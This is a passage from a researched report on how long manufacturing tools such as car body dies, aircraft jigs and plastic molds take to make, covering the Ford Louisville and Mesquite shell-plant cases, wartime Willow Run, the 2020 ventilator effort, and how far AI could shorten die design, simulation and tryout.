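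| Sports car | 25 | 12 | 11 | 48 |
| Premium | 23 | 21 | 9 | 53 |

Other sources give similar times for Chinese companies. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) reports that Chinese electric-car makers develop a model in under two years, whereas conventional cars used to take at least four. World Auto Forum's *How China’s new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla* gives 18 months as the shortest time for a new or redesigned model. AlixPartners (2025), another consultancy, says Chinese companies reach the market twice as fast as their rivals and invest 40 to 50% less.

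Older carmakers are getting faster too. Toyota's team in China has cut its development time to as little as two years, according to Caixin. Renault developed its latest Twingo in 21 months and expects the Dacia Hipster to take only 16, TechSpot reports. That forecast is short, since a full set of body dies alone can take 16 or 17 months.

### How much of the Chinese lead comes from tooling?

McKinsey's *Automotive product development* estimates how many months the fast companies save with each of their methods. The estimates draw on company announcements, outside data and interviews with industry experts.

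| Method | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| More simulation and better-organized testing | 9–11 months |
| Developing software separately from hardware | 3–10 months |
| Making more parts in-house and working closely with suppliers | 3–4 months |
| Faster tooling | 1–4 months |
| Fewer models and more shared parts | 1–3 months |
| Quicker decisions and closer project management | 1–3 months |

Tooling accounts for roughly 5 to 19% of the 21 months by which new electric-car makers are faster than mass-market ones. The share is rough because the individual savings add up to between 18 and 35 months. The high end exceeds the actual difference, so some of the savings must overlap.

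The breakdown by stage supports this. Styling and design validation account for 18 months of the 21-month difference, the stage that includes tooling for only two, and factory preparation for one. Premium carmakers, however, spend 21 months on engineering, tooling and testing, compared with five at the new companies. The chart doesn't separate tooling from the other work in that stage, so it doesn't show how much of that gap is due to dies.

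Five months is also much too short to make a complete set of body dies. A new electric-car maker has 14 months between the end of design validation and the start of production. If its dies take 16 or 17 months, work on them must begin two or three months before validation ends, unless the toolmaker can overlap design and building. A mass-market carmaker has 17 months, just enough to wait for a validated design before starting its dies. Starting early therefore matters more for a fast project, as it did for the Japanese companies in the 1980s.

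McKinsey reports that Chinese companies use simulation and early reviews to begin tooling sooner, and that they mold small batches of test parts in polymer molds instead of metal ones. Caixin says some also use temporary dies for prototypes. These temporary tools let engineers test a car while toolmakers are still working on the production tools. However, a part from a temporary tool may differ slightly from the production part, so a good test result doesn't prove that the production tool will work.

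Shorter testing may have made some cars less reliable. Caixin cites the research firm J.D. Power, which found significantly more reliability problems in China's electric and hybrid cars than in its conventional ones, and partly blames shorter development and too little durability testing. From January 2027, China will require at least 15,000 km of reliability testing for electric and hybrid cars before they go on sale. At an assumed 500 km a day, one car would finish in a month, so the rule by itself shouldn't add much to a two-year project.

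### New and converted car plants

A carmaker may also have to build or convert a factory. Denain and Rivière (2026) say in the research organization Epoch AI's report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and that Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Company announcements and news reports suggest that both took longer, especially Louisville.

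Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) reports that the Shanghai factory took ten months to go from groundbreaking in January 2019 to "production ready" in October. By then the plant was making complete trial cars, from the body shop through painting to final assembly. Tesla doesn't give the date of the first trial car, so it may have come eight months after groundbreaking. But the company was still waiting for its manufacturing license and couldn't yet deliver cars.

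The Shanghai plant also had the advantage of making an existing car, the Model 3. Tesla built almost 80,000 of them in the United States in that quarter alone, so its engineers already knew which tools the car needed and what had gone wrong with the first ones. And measuring from groundbreaking leaves out any tool design or ordering done before construction.

Ford's Louisville conversion has been less successful, or is at least unfinished. Ford announced it in August 2025 as part of a $1.9 billion investment in the plant, according to the State of Kentucky (2025). The plant will make the Fathom, an electric pickup truck.

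| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Scheduled last day of work on the old models, according to InsideEVs |
| February 2026 | Crews have cleared much of the old equipment, according to Work Truck |
| 13 August 2026 | Ford says the conversion is finished, then corrects itself and says it is still underway |
| 18 November 2026 | Ford reports shipping the first battery cells to Louisville for prototypes |
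| First quarter of 2027 | Ford plans to start building prototypes with production-qualified parts |
| Later in 2027 | Ford plans to build trucks for customers |

Kothari reported the August correction in *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck*. The November date comes from Ford (2026), and the plans for 2027 come from Ford's August announcement.

Denain and Rivière's figure of eight to ten months can't describe a finished conversion, because the plant had been shut for only about four months when they published it in April 2026. The figure resembles a forecast reported in Electrek's *Ford is preparing for an all-new EV at its Louisville assembly plant*. Before the work began, a local union president said the retooling could take upwards of ten months.

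Ford's schedule puts the first prototypes with production-qualified parts about 12 to 15 months after the plant's shutdown, and the first customer trucks 15 to 24 months after it. The schedule may slip, since *Ford's $30,000 Fathom EV pickup production launch faces uncertainty* (Johnson, 2026) reported doubts about the launch in September.

It isn't clear that tooling sets the Fathom's launch date. Lee (2026) reports in *Ford Built 5,000 Fathom Castings, But None Will Reach Customers* that Ford had made 5,000 of the truck's large castings by late October, all for prototypes. The casting dies must therefore work well enough to make parts in quantity. Ford still has to show that those parts, the new assembly equipment and the workers can together produce a truck it can sell.

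Ford also redesigned its Louisville factory to make the work easier. Workers will build the front, the rear and the battery section separately, then join them near the end. They can bolt in the seats and dashboard without climbing into a finished body. Kothari reports that Ford expects this to cut assembly time by 15%. To make the change, Ford had to clear out about 25,000 tons of old equipment, pour 230,000 square feet (about 21,000 m²) of concrete and retrain the workforce. The new jobs will need less bending and twisting, but a novice still may not be able to do them.

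Denain and Rivière estimate that a completely new factory takes six to nine months in China at best, 10 to 12 months usually, and two years or more in most Western countries. A carmaker can order its dies while the building goes up. In the West, the building could easily take longer than the dies, but in China it could be finished before them if the carmaker waits until groundbreaking to order.

### Lay-up molds, forging dies and casting tools for aircraft

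Aircraft need several kinds of tooling besides the assembly jigs, which can take two years for a wing.

Workers or machines make a carbon-fiber wing skin by laying strips of resin-soaked fiber on a lay-up mold, a tool with the shape of the finished surface. They seal the skin under a plastic bag, pump out the air and cure it in an autoclave, a large pressurized oven. The resin hardens at around 180 °C, so the part takes the shape the mold has at that temperature.

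A steel mold 10 m long grows by about 19 mm when it heats from 20 °C to 180 °C, while the carbon fiber hardly grows at all. Toolmakers therefore often use Invar, an alloy of iron and nickel that would grow by only 2 or 3 mm. Invar is expensive and slow to machine. The toolmaker has to form and weld thick plates, relieve the stresses, cut the surface, check it for leaks and measure it. If the first cured parts spring out of shape when they leave the mold, the toolmaker has to cut the surface again.

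A lay-up mold also can't be used for another part until the current one has been laid up and cured. If each skin occupies its mold for three days, one mold can make about ten skins a month, so a factory that needs 20 a month has to buy a second.

For highly loaded parts such as landing gear, a forge squeezes hot metal between two steel dies. After the dies are cut, engineers usually section an early forging to check the metal's internal grain. The forge then has to heat-treat later pieces, and a machine shop has to cut them to size. The largest parts need one of a small number of giant presses, so a die may be finished before a press is free. A manufacturer can avoid the wait for a die by cutting the first parts from a solid block, but this takes many more machine hours and wastes a lot of metal.

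Turbine blades and other complicated metal parts often begin as wax. A die molds a wax copy of the part, called a pattern, and workers dip it repeatedly in ceramic slurry to build up a shell. They then melt out the wax and pour in the metal. A hollow blade also needs a ceramic core to form its cooling passages, and the core needs its own die. The toolmaker has to allow for the combined size changes of the wax, ceramic and metal. Each round of corrections is slow because the shell has to dry between coats. For early parts, a foundry can skip the wax die by 3D printing the pattern.

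Few lead times for individual molds and dies on current airliners are public, but the dates of a whole program set an upper limit. Boeing launched the 777X, a large airliner with carbon-fiber wings, in November 2013. It broke ground on a new factory for the wings in October 2014 and opened it 19 months later, in May 2016. Production of the first aircraft began in October 2017, almost four years after launch. The tools took less time than that, because those four years also included much of the design work.

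### Is it a tooling delay or a certification delay?

When Boeing launched the 777X, it planned to start production in 2017 and deliver the first aircraft in 2020. Production started in 2017 as planned, but the aircraft first flew in January 2020, and in October 2025 Boeing postponed the first delivery to 2027.

By the time an aircraft first flies, its manufacturer has tools for all its parts. Those tools may be too slow for the planned production rate, but that would limit the number of deliveries, not prevent the first one. Most of the seven years between the first flight and the planned delivery are therefore due to testing, certification and the problems that engineers found, and faster toolmaking would have saved very little of that time.

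One kind of delay can cause the other. If a regulator's test reveals a weak bracket, engineers may have to change the bracket's forging die and the jig that holds it, and the new bracket may need testing again. Asking whether the factory could build the design today helps tell the two delays apart. If it could, but the regulator hasn't approved the design, new tools won't help.

This problem is milder for cars. Tesla's Shanghai plant was making trial cars in October 2019 while it waited for its license, but the wait lasted only months because the Model 3 was already on sale elsewhere.

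### How electronics makers test a design and its tools

Electronics companies usually make three rounds of trial products before they start production. The names vary, and so does the number of units.

The engineering validation test (EVT) build checks whether the design works. The circuit boards are real, but the company may 3D print or machine the housings because it doesn't have molds yet. Engineers look for faults such as overheating or a weak radio signal.

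The design validation build, or DVT, uses housings from the production molds. The company drops the products, heats them, wets them and wears out their buttons. It also sends some to laboratories for safety and radio approval. A 3D-printed housing wouldn't be good enough for these tests, because it can break differently from a molded one.

The production validation build, or PVT, tests the factory. Ordinary operators use the production fixtures and test equipment at close to the planned speed. If the build goes well, the company can often sell these units.

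In an invented schedule for a handheld scanner, the company starts EVT in week 0 and releases the housing design in week 4. The steel molds need ten weeks, so usable housings arrive in week 14 and DVT starts in week 15. Testing lasts six weeks, during which the toolmaker makes small corrections to the molds and adds their surface texture. PVT starts in week 22 and production in week 25, about six months after the first build.

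The molds take up ten of those 25 weeks. The company could start them in week 0 by freezing the scanner's exterior design before it has tested the electronics. If the revised circuit boards were ready in time, DVT could start in week 11 and production in week 21. But if EVT showed that the battery had to be thicker, the company might have to modify the molds or buy new ones.

A failure in DVT can also take more time in the laboratory than in the tool shop. If a corner cracks in the drop test, the toolmaker might thicken it in a few days by cutting a little more steel from the mold. The company then has to mold new housings, assemble more scanners and repeat any test that the change could affect.

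### How phone makers retool every year

Large phone makers release new models every year by overlapping generations, since each model takes longer than a year to develop. If a phone takes 24 months from concept to launch, a company that launches one every September always has two in development. Toolmakers can cut molds for next year's phone while the factory is still making this year's.

A metal phone case usually starts as a block or a rough shape that general-purpose milling machines cut down. For a new model, the factory keeps many of these machines and changes the fixtures, cutters and programs. This is much quicker than buying a new welding line, but a large launch can require thousands of machines and fixtures. Suppose a company wants ten million cases in 60 days, and each takes 20 minutes of milling. One machine running nonstop would make 4,320 cases in that time, so the company would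 need more than 2,300 machines, each with at least one fixture.

A late tool matters less when a factory uses many copies of it. A plastic case that takes 30 seconds to mold would need about 58 cavities to reach ten million in 60 days. If the toolmaker delivers only 57 on time, the factory loses less than 2% of its output and can still launch. A car factory with only one die set for its left front door would have to wait if that set were late.

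The other advantage is having suppliers nearby. In a manufacturing cluster such as Shenzhen, a phone maker can find moldmakers, fixture shops and component suppliers within a few hours' drive. If sample parts took four days to reach an overseas customer, shipping would add 12 days over three correction loops, while an engineer in the same city could look at each sample the day it was made. Denain and Rivière describe the same advantage for Chinese makers of robot gears, who can revise their products much faster than Japanese competitors whose suppliers and customers are spread out.

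A small company can't easily copy all this. It can use the same cluster, but the moldmakers have less reason to put its order first, and it may not be able to pay a second team to develop next year's product. Tooling may not be its main problem, since a new chip or display can take longer to get than a mold.

### The three industries compared

The times below start and end at different events, so the columns can't be subtracted from each other. The aircraft jig times come from Millar and Kihlman and from Jefferson and colleagues. The car die times come from an undated article by a mold seller.

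| Industry | Longest-lead tool | Tool lead time | Time to start of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Full set of body-panel dies | 16–17 months, from the start of die design to the end of correction | 24 months from concept at new electric-car makers, 45–53 months at older ones (McKinsey, 2025) |
| Aircraft | Wing assembly jig | About 24 months, sometimes more (2009 and 2015) | Boeing 777X: about 6 years from launch to first flight, and more than 13 to the first delivery, planned for 2027 |
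| Electronics | Steel mold for the housing | Usually 6–12 weeks, mostly from order to delivery | About 6 months from the first EVT build (invented schedule) |

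## How fast has industry tooled up in emergencies?

The fastest well-known emergency project delivered its first ventilators, which were an existing type, about a month after the companies first spoke. Ford took 18 months from its first contract to finish a bomber at a new plant, and 36 months to reach the planned production rate. An American artillery-shell plant had made no usable parts more than three years after the Army ordered it. All three projects had ample money and high priority.

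### Willow Run

Consolidated Aircraft, a San Diego company, was aiming to build one B-24 bomber a day when Ford executives visited in January 1941. Overnight, Ford's manufacturing chief, Charles Sorensen, sketched a plant that would finish one every hour (Sherman and Shackman, *Willow Run's Glory Days*). Ford received its first contract, for sections of the airplane, around the middle of March and broke ground at Willow Run, Michigan, five weeks later.

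Ford couldn't simply copy the B-24. Sorensen found no blueprints at Consolidated, whose workers fitted the major components individually, so each airplane was different. Consolidated also had little experience with the bomber. It had completed only seven when the Army decided to bring in other manufacturers, according to Quigley, who wrote about the plant for Warfare History Network.

Ford sent a first group of 240 people to San Diego to learn how to build the airplane. About 900 people then designed the main tools, working day and night, seven days a week. Ford's engineers also changed parts of the airplane to suit mass production. For example, Ford used three large castings to make a landing gear pivot that Consolidated made from many pieces of steel, with nearly 100 welds that each needed an X-ray.

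The bomber eventually required more than 30,000 stamping dies, as many as eight or nine new car models would need. Over the 36 months between the first contract and peak output, that averages about 190 a week. Sherman and Shackman don't give a number for fixtures, but Assembly Magazine reports that Ford developed a wide variety, including one for joining the fuselage to the wing, and that new procedures cut wing assembly from 13 days to one hour. The one hour may be the interval between finished wings, not the time spent on each.

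| Date | Months after first contract | Progress at Willow Run |
|---|---|---|
| November 1941 | 8 | Production of parts begins |
| September 1942 | 18 | First complete B-24 |
| January 1943 | 22 | 31 airplanes in the month |
| June 1943 | 27 | 190 airplanes in the month |
| March 1944 | 36 | 453 airplanes in 468 working hours |

These dates match a forecast by William Knudsen, the car executive who helped run American war production. According to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*, Knudsen expected industry to need 18 months to get its tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output. The match is almost too close, and the article relies on a historian's retelling, so the numbers may have been adjusted in hindsight.

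Other industrial conversions went faster than Willow Run, at least as measured by capacity. According to the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the government paid almost 90% of the cost of expanding and converting factories, and the necessary capacity was virtually complete before the United States had been at war for a year, or by December 1942. But output could lag behind capacity. Willow Run counted as a finished factory by then, yet it made only 31 airplanes in January 1943.

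Hiring, training and housing workers contributed to the slow start, as did toolmaking. Ford had 42,331 people working at the plant by the end of 1943, many of them new to factory work, and ran a school to teach skills such as riveting. By early 1942 there were no rooms left to rent within 15 miles. Even so, Willow Run is the closest of the three cases to redesigned production, because Ford changed the product, the process and the tools together and staffed the line largely with beginners.

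### The cost of changing a bomber after the dies were cut

Aircraft executives warned that design changes would disrupt Ford's assembly lines and turn expensive tooling into scrap, according to Assembly Magazine. The B-24 had 450,000 parts, not counting rivets, compared with about 15,000 in a car of the time. The Army also kept asking for changes as crews learned what the airplane needed in combat.

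Ford's choice of dies had made such changes harder. Aircraft companies usually formed aluminum with soft metal dies, which they thought were gentler on the parts. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* explains that Ford switched to hard steel dies, which proved more precise and lasted longer. Steel dies suited a run of thousands of identical airplanes, but when a part's design changes, a shop has to machine a steel die again or replace it. It can melt down a soft die and cast a new one fairly quickly.

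The Army responded by leaving many changes off the line. Willow Run and the other plants kept building a fixed version, and separate modification centers then altered the finished airplanes. This let the plants keep their tools and production rate, but it moved the delay to after assembly. General Aviation News (2020) reports that more than 900 new B-24s were waiting for modification in January 1945. Tooling was not the only cause of that queue, because the centers were giving priority to a newer bomber, the B-29.

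These histories don't give the cost of the scrapped dies, but they show that the price of a B-24 from Willow Run fell from $238,000 in 1942 to $137,000 in 1944, so the hard tools probably paid for themselves once output was high. In 1942, however, Ford's net output was only 56 airplanes, and other companies assembled most of those.

### Thirty thousand ventilators

General Motors and Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker, announced their partnership on 20 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread through the United States. They first planned to make Ventec's existing VOCSN, a machine that combined several kinds of breathing treatment, according to the news text posted with Dailymotion's *V.P. Mike Pence Tours GM and Ventec's Ventilator Facility*. They then chose the V+Pro, a simpler ventilator based on the VOCSN.

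The federal government ordered 30,000 ventilators on 8 April 2020 for $489.4 million, Respiratory Therapy reported. Six days later, General Motors (2020) announced the start of mass production in Kokomo, Indiana. The first ventilators reached hospitals that week. In less than a month, General Motors and Ventec had found suppliers for hundreds of parts, designed a manufacturing process and converted the plant, while still hiring workers, according to Just Auto.

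Four weeks is less than the 6 to 12 weeks a steel mold usually takes, so the first ventilators must have been made with existing tools, temporary tools or tools that suppliers built unusually fast. The order was also small enough that many parts could have come from aluminum molds, which can last tens of thousands of cycles. There is no public record of which of these methods the suppliers used.

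The delivery schedule allowed time for tools that took longer to make. General Motors planned to ship just over 600 machines in April. Michigan Public (2020) reported that the contract called for more than 6,000 by the end of May and all 30,000 by August, so about 24,000 were due after May. A steel mold ordered in late March could have been making parts by then.

Priority helped because much of a tool's lead time is normally spent waiting. The government issued the contract under the Defense Production Act, which required General Motors to put the ventilators ahead of its other orders and could also be used to make suppliers sell it parts. The US Food and Drug Administration had relaxed its rules in March, so manufacturers could change a ventilator's parts or where it was made without the usual review. It is unknown how many days this saved.

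GM and Ventec finished their order for 30,000 ventilators in 154 days, according to Inside INdiana Business' *GM, Ventec Complete Order for 30K Ventilators*. That is an average of about 195 a day, counting weekends. Most ventilator plants made only tens a week, according to ASME's *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*. But Michigan Public reported that most of the machines GM and Ventec made were due well after the expected peak of the pandemic.

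### Artillery shells from 2022 to 2026

The US Army was making about 14,000 155 mm shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It first aimed for 85,000 a month by 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Boost 155mm Ammo Production To 85,000 Rounds Per Month*, then raised the goal to 100,000 and brought the date forward to October 2025.

Vandiver (2026) reports that the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) found that the Army had reached only about 36,000 shells a month by March 2026. It had spent $4.5 billion on shell production by September 2025. Output had grown by roughly 27% a year, compared with Denain and Rivière's estimate of 70% for American and European production combined.

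A metal-parts plant makes a shell's hollow steel body, and another plant fills it with explosive. The inspectors named the metal parts as the limiting factor in reaching 100,000 shells a month, according to Army Times (2026). The rates below come from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

| Metal-parts plant | Planned bodies per month | Bodies per month in March 2026 |
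|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | About 46,000 |

The plants were making about 10,000 more shell bodies a month than the Army was making finished shells. Some of those extra bodies may have been in transit, but the gap suggests that metal parts weren't the only problem. An Army official said in 2024 that explosives and propellants took a long time to get into production (Roaten, *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*). The filling plants should be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, well above the monthly output of bodies now planned.

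### The new line at Mesquite

The Army hired General Dynamics in November 2022 to set up three production lines at Mesquite. The company already made shell bodies in Scranton by pressing very hot steel in large forging presses. It could have copied that process, but it proposed equipment from the Turkish company Repkon instead. The Repkon process adds a step called flow-forming, in which a fast-spinning machine squeezes and rolls the metal into shape.

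The equipment was designed for the M107, an older shell made from a different steel. The Army wanted the newer M795, which is slightly longer and heavier. Officials chose the M107 equipment because they expected that adapting equipment already on the market would be faster than ordering new M795 equipment, according to inspectors quoted in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026).

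ProPublica interviewed 36 current and former employees of the company and the government about what followed. Neither the Army nor General Dynamics saw a complete Repkon line running before the deal, and the Army ordered three lines without proof that one could make the M795. The Army replied that formal testing wasn't possible until the machinery was installed. A General Dynamics spokesman called the reporting a mischaracterization but didn't specify any errors.

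The plant opened in May 2024, 18 months after the contract, but it had already missed a test meant to show it could make acceptable shells. Former workers described presses that misshaped nearly every shell body and flow-forming machines that cracked the steel. The plant missed the deadlines for its first two lines in November 2024 and April 2025. The Army stopped work on two of the three lines in August 2025.

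General Dynamics is now replacing most of the Repkon equipment with traditional machines like those in Scranton, and expects to start production in 2027. The planned rate has fallen to 20,000 bodies a month. If the new schedule holds, the option that was supposed to save time will have taken more than four years. Ordering traditional machines in 2022 might have been quicker, but trouble upgrading equipment had also put the Scranton plant far behind its target.

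The presses, robots, software and building at Mesquite reportedly had problems, so the delay there can't be attributed to the dies alone. Public accounts don't break down the weeks lost by cause.

### Did copying a proven product save time?

| | Willow Run | Ventilators | Mesquite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | January 1941 plan, March 1941 contract | 20 March 2020 partnership, 8 April contract | November 2022 contract |
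| Tool orders | From 1941, exact dates unknown | From about late March 2020 | From late 2022 |
| First acceptable unit | September 1942 | Mid-April 2020 | None by August 2026 |
| Original plan | One bomber an hour | 30,000 by the end of August 2020 | 30,000 bodies a month by October 2025 |
| Outcome | Reached the rate in March 1944 | Delivered the order in 154 days | Replacing most of the equipment |

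The fastest project used a proven design, and so did a less famous emergency project at Willow Run. In 1953 a fire ravaged a General Motors transmission factory. Sherman and Shackman report that the company took twelve weeks to convert Willow Run to make the same kind of transmission. General Motors already knew how to make it and which tools it needed.

But Mesquite failed with a proven product, the M795, because its production process was unproven. A company that redesigns production for beginners may likewise lose years, even if it keeps the same product.

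Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, gives another example, the Stinger anti-aircraft missile. The United States hadn't bought one for 18 years when the Army ordered replacements in May 2022, within 20 days of getting the money. But some electronic components were no longer sold and needed a redesign, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. In 2025 the Army and the manufacturer expected the first deliveries in mid-2026 at the earliest, four years after the order.

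Loidolt compared four missiles and found that production rose most for those the military had been buying steadily before the war. Output of the advanced PAC-3 MSE interceptor doubled between 2022 and 2024, while output of the Javelin, a simpler anti-tank missile whose lines had been barely active, rose 14%. The sample is small and wasn't chosen at random, but the result fits the other cases. Speeding up a running line, with suppliers still making the parts, seems easier than restarting one from good drawings.

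The product's size and complexity also matter. A ventilator has hundreds of parts and fits on a table, while a bomber is far larger and more complex, so even perfect drawings would not have let Ford deliver bombers in a month. With only three cases, we can't separate the effect of copying from the effect of making a smaller, simpler product.

### Were spare toolmakers and machines available?

Ford could draw on a car industry that regularly made thousands of dies for new models. The government halted car production in early 1942, which freed much of that capacity for war work. Ford probably could not have obtained 30,000 dies without it, and the first bomber still took 18 months.

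American car plants had also stopped in March 2020, this time because of the pandemic. General Motors had idle buildings and engineers, and many of its suppliers had idle machines. In a normal year, a company needing the same help would have had to wait behind other customers or pay them to give up their places.

The United States had much less spare capacity in 2022. General Dynamics was the only company making 155 mm shell bodies in the country, mostly in a century-old plant. The Repkon equipment was spare capacity in the sense that it was ready to buy, and that availability tempted the Army to accept the risk. But it was the wrong kind, because idle machines shorten a project only if they can make the part without much adaptation.

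### The missing failures

These cases are a biased sample of emergency projects. People remember Willow Run because it eventually finished a bomber an hour. In 1942 people called it "Willit Run?", and Senator Harry Truman led an investigation of it. If the war had ended that year, Willow Run might now be known as an expensive mistake. Mesquite is well documented because it failed with public money and inspectors looked into it. A private company that gives up on a new production line usually leaves no public record.

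Official announcements favor successes too. Loidolt points out that a 2024 Pentagon statement listed only the weapons whose output had risen. Forecasts made during a project can be just as misleading. In June 2025 the Army's armaments chief expected to reach 100,000 shells a month only a few months late, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). Nine months later, output was about a third of that rate.

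Loidolt describes a 1982 Pentagon exercise that tested mobilization plans across the military, which makes it less selective evidence than a single chosen project. Its conclusion was that a six-month surge would increase production only negligibly, because some parts had long lead times, specialized equipment was scarce, and some essential components came from only one subcontractor.

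## Which parts of tooling time could AI shorten?

AI can already speed up design, simulation and machine programming, but those tasks take up a small share of the time needed to make a large die. If design had taken no time, the average American lead time in the 2002 die benchmark would have been only 13% shorter. Reducing the number of correction loops would save more. Nearly all the results published in 2025 and 2026 come from single tasks done on a computer. Timed comparisons of making a whole tool with and without AI are hard to find.

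### Five kinds of time

| Kind of time | Examples | How AI could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Designing a die, choosing simulation settings, programming a machine | By doing the work faster |
| Waiting | A customer's approval, a busy milling machine | By answering questions at once and scheduling jobs better |
| Machine running | Milling, spark erosion and the hand fitting that follows | By keeping machines cutting for more hours a week |
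| Physical change | Casting, cooling, heat treatment, transport | Hardly at all |
| Trial | Pressing a panel, measuring it, reworking the die | By choosing better corrections, so that the die needs fewer trials |

Most steps in a schedule mix several of these. "Patterns and castings" took the American shops 5.8 weeks, which included cutting the foam by machine, waiting for the foundry to start the job, letting the iron cool and delivering the casting by truck. An AI might find a foundry with a free slot, but it can't make the iron cool faster. Most of the time in a design review may be spent waiting for the customer's next meeting rather than thinking.

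### The speed-up rule

If the steps follow one another, each step's new time is its old time divided by its own speed-up:

new total = (step A ÷ its speed-up) + (step B ÷ its speed-up) + … + the steps that don't speed up

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the 2002 benchmark, design took the American shops 4.6 of 34.4 weeks. If AI made design ten times as fast, the total would be:

4.6 ÷ 10 + 29.8 ≈ 30.3 weeks

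If design took no time, the total would be 29.8 weeks, only half a week less than if design were ten times faster.

The Japanese shops spent 5.3 of their 19.5 weeks on design, so removing that step would cut the total by about 27%, to 14.2 weeks. The number of weeks saved is similar, but the share is larger because those shops had already shortened machining and tryout.

The benchmark doesn't divide machining and assembly any further, so the next cases assume that the American shops' 16.4 weeks consisted of 5.5 weeks of cutting (440 machine hours at 80 hours a week), 5.5 weeks of waiting and 5.4 weeks of assembly by hand. They also assume that the 7.6 weeks of tryout consisted of five equal loops.

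| Change | New American total | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Design takes no time | 29.8 weeks | 13% |
| The machine cuts for 140 hours a week instead of 80 | 32.0 weeks | 7% |
| Waiting between machining and assembly jobs is half as long | 31.7 weeks | 8% |
| Tryout takes one loop instead of five | 28.3 weeks | 18% |
| All four together | 18.6 weeks | 46% |

Even with all four changes, the American shops would be only about a week faster than the Japanese shops were in 2002. Well-organized shops already do, without AI, much of what AI could do for a slow shop.

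A plastic mold has less metal to cut, so design and approval take up a larger share of the schedule. The 14-week toaster-base mold spent three weeks on review, design and approval, and another three on two correction loops. If AI cut the first three weeks to one, and the mold needed one loop instead of two, the total would fall by 25%, to 10.5 weeks. This schedule works only if the company orders the hot runner as soon as it approves the design at the end of week 1. The hot runner then arrives at the end of week 7, just before assembly.

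AI could also save time indirectly by designing parts that need simpler dies, like those of the Japanese shops. Removing a cam during design would save little design time but could save days of fitting later.

Software can now make some large design changes by itself. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) tested a language model on a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open. The model changed about 1,650 values in the stent's computer design and, within 15 simulations, reduced the strain by a third, for $19 in model fees. A conventional optimization program starting from the same design reduced it by only a tenth. An independent, more detailed simulation of a design from the pilot sessions showed a smaller improvement, 14%. Stents are not pressed from sheet steel with cam dies, so the result shows only that AI can search a complicated design. A die maker would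 have to give it a different goal.

### How much would fewer loops save?

Hammett and colleagues reported five to nine loops over nine to 14 weeks. If the five loops took nine weeks and the nine loops took 14, each loop lasted about 1.6 to 1.8 weeks. Getting down to one loop would then save:

9 − 1.8 ≈ 7 weeks, or 14 − 1.6 ≈ 12 weeks

That is more time than all of design takes. The estimate assumes that all loops take equally long, but a shop that scans the panel thoroughly and plans a better correction may spend longer on the one remaining loop. The 12 weeks also can't be subtracted from the benchmark's 34.4 weeks, because tryout took only 7.6 weeks there.

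Conventional software has already produced savings like this in favorable cases. *Software for Manufacturing*, a trade article posted by the simulation vendor AutoForm, describes two high-strength steel parts made by Richard Tool & Die. One loop was enough for these parts with software that adjusted the die surface for predicted springback, whereas some of the shop's earlier panels had needed more than ten. Vendors tend to publish their best examples, and the earlier panels may have been harder.

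*Multi-Stage Forming Process Design through an Innovative, Iterative Full-Cycle Simulation* applies the same idea to an aluminum hood, repeating the simulation of every forming stage with automatic corrections for springback. Neither method depends on recent AI. AI could save the full seven to 12 weeks only where shops still don't use this software, or where it fails.

### What AI has done in forming simulation

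*When AI Bends Metal* (Tarraf, Kassem-Manthey and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant timed comparison. It describes a program that chose simulation settings for a car's roof part, such as clamping force and sheet thickness. The program learned from simulations of other parts, including a fender and a fuel cap housing, then picked each new trial by estimating which settings could improve the result most.

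An expert found good settings after 661 minutes. The program found better ones on its first attempt, 3.9 to 8.7 times sooner. The comparison is uneven because the expert used a six-core PC and the program ran on a 48-core server. The expert needed about 12 minutes on average to choose new settings, so most of the 661 minutes went into running simulations.

Even an 8.7-fold speed-up saves less than ten hours here. A die set may need several such searches, but the lead time would change much only if those searches added up to weeks. The gain may be larger for a company without an expert. On another part, a beam, an unskilled user needed seven attempts to get 60% of the panel into the safe range, while the program needed at most four. Tarraf and colleagues still want an expert to check that the final settings would work in practice.

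Other researchers are replacing the simulation with a neural network. *StampFormer* (Luo, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) trains one on 6,000 conventional simulations of a structural car panel, which varied its shape and its steel or aluminum. The network predicts thinning, strain and movement of the sheet in under a second, while a conventional simulation takes hours.

The average error was below 8.5% for thinning and strain. For the sheet's movement, the mean squared error was below 1.2 mm², or a typical error of up to about 1.1 mm. This accuracy may be good enough to reject a shape that would tear, but critical surfaces on a panel often have a tolerance of 0.5 mm. The training simulations also stopped at the end of pressing, before springback. The network was trained on only one type of panel, so a door or hood would probably need thousands of new simulations.

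*A finite-element-inspired bipartite graph learned simulator for manufacturability assessment* (2026) presents such models as a complement to full simulation for checking early designs. They could keep a bad design from reaching the die shop, which might save more time than faster simulation. Luo and colleagues didn't test whether their network reduced physical tryout.

### What AI has done in mold design and machine programming

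Qiu and colleagues built AIMold, which drafts a mold from a computer model of a plastic part. They paid professional mold engineers to design more than 3,850 molds for parts with side holes and other awkward features. They trained the system on about 90% of the designs and tested it on the rest, where it chose the right direction for removing the part about 91% of the time. It then generated the two mold halves and any extra moving pieces.

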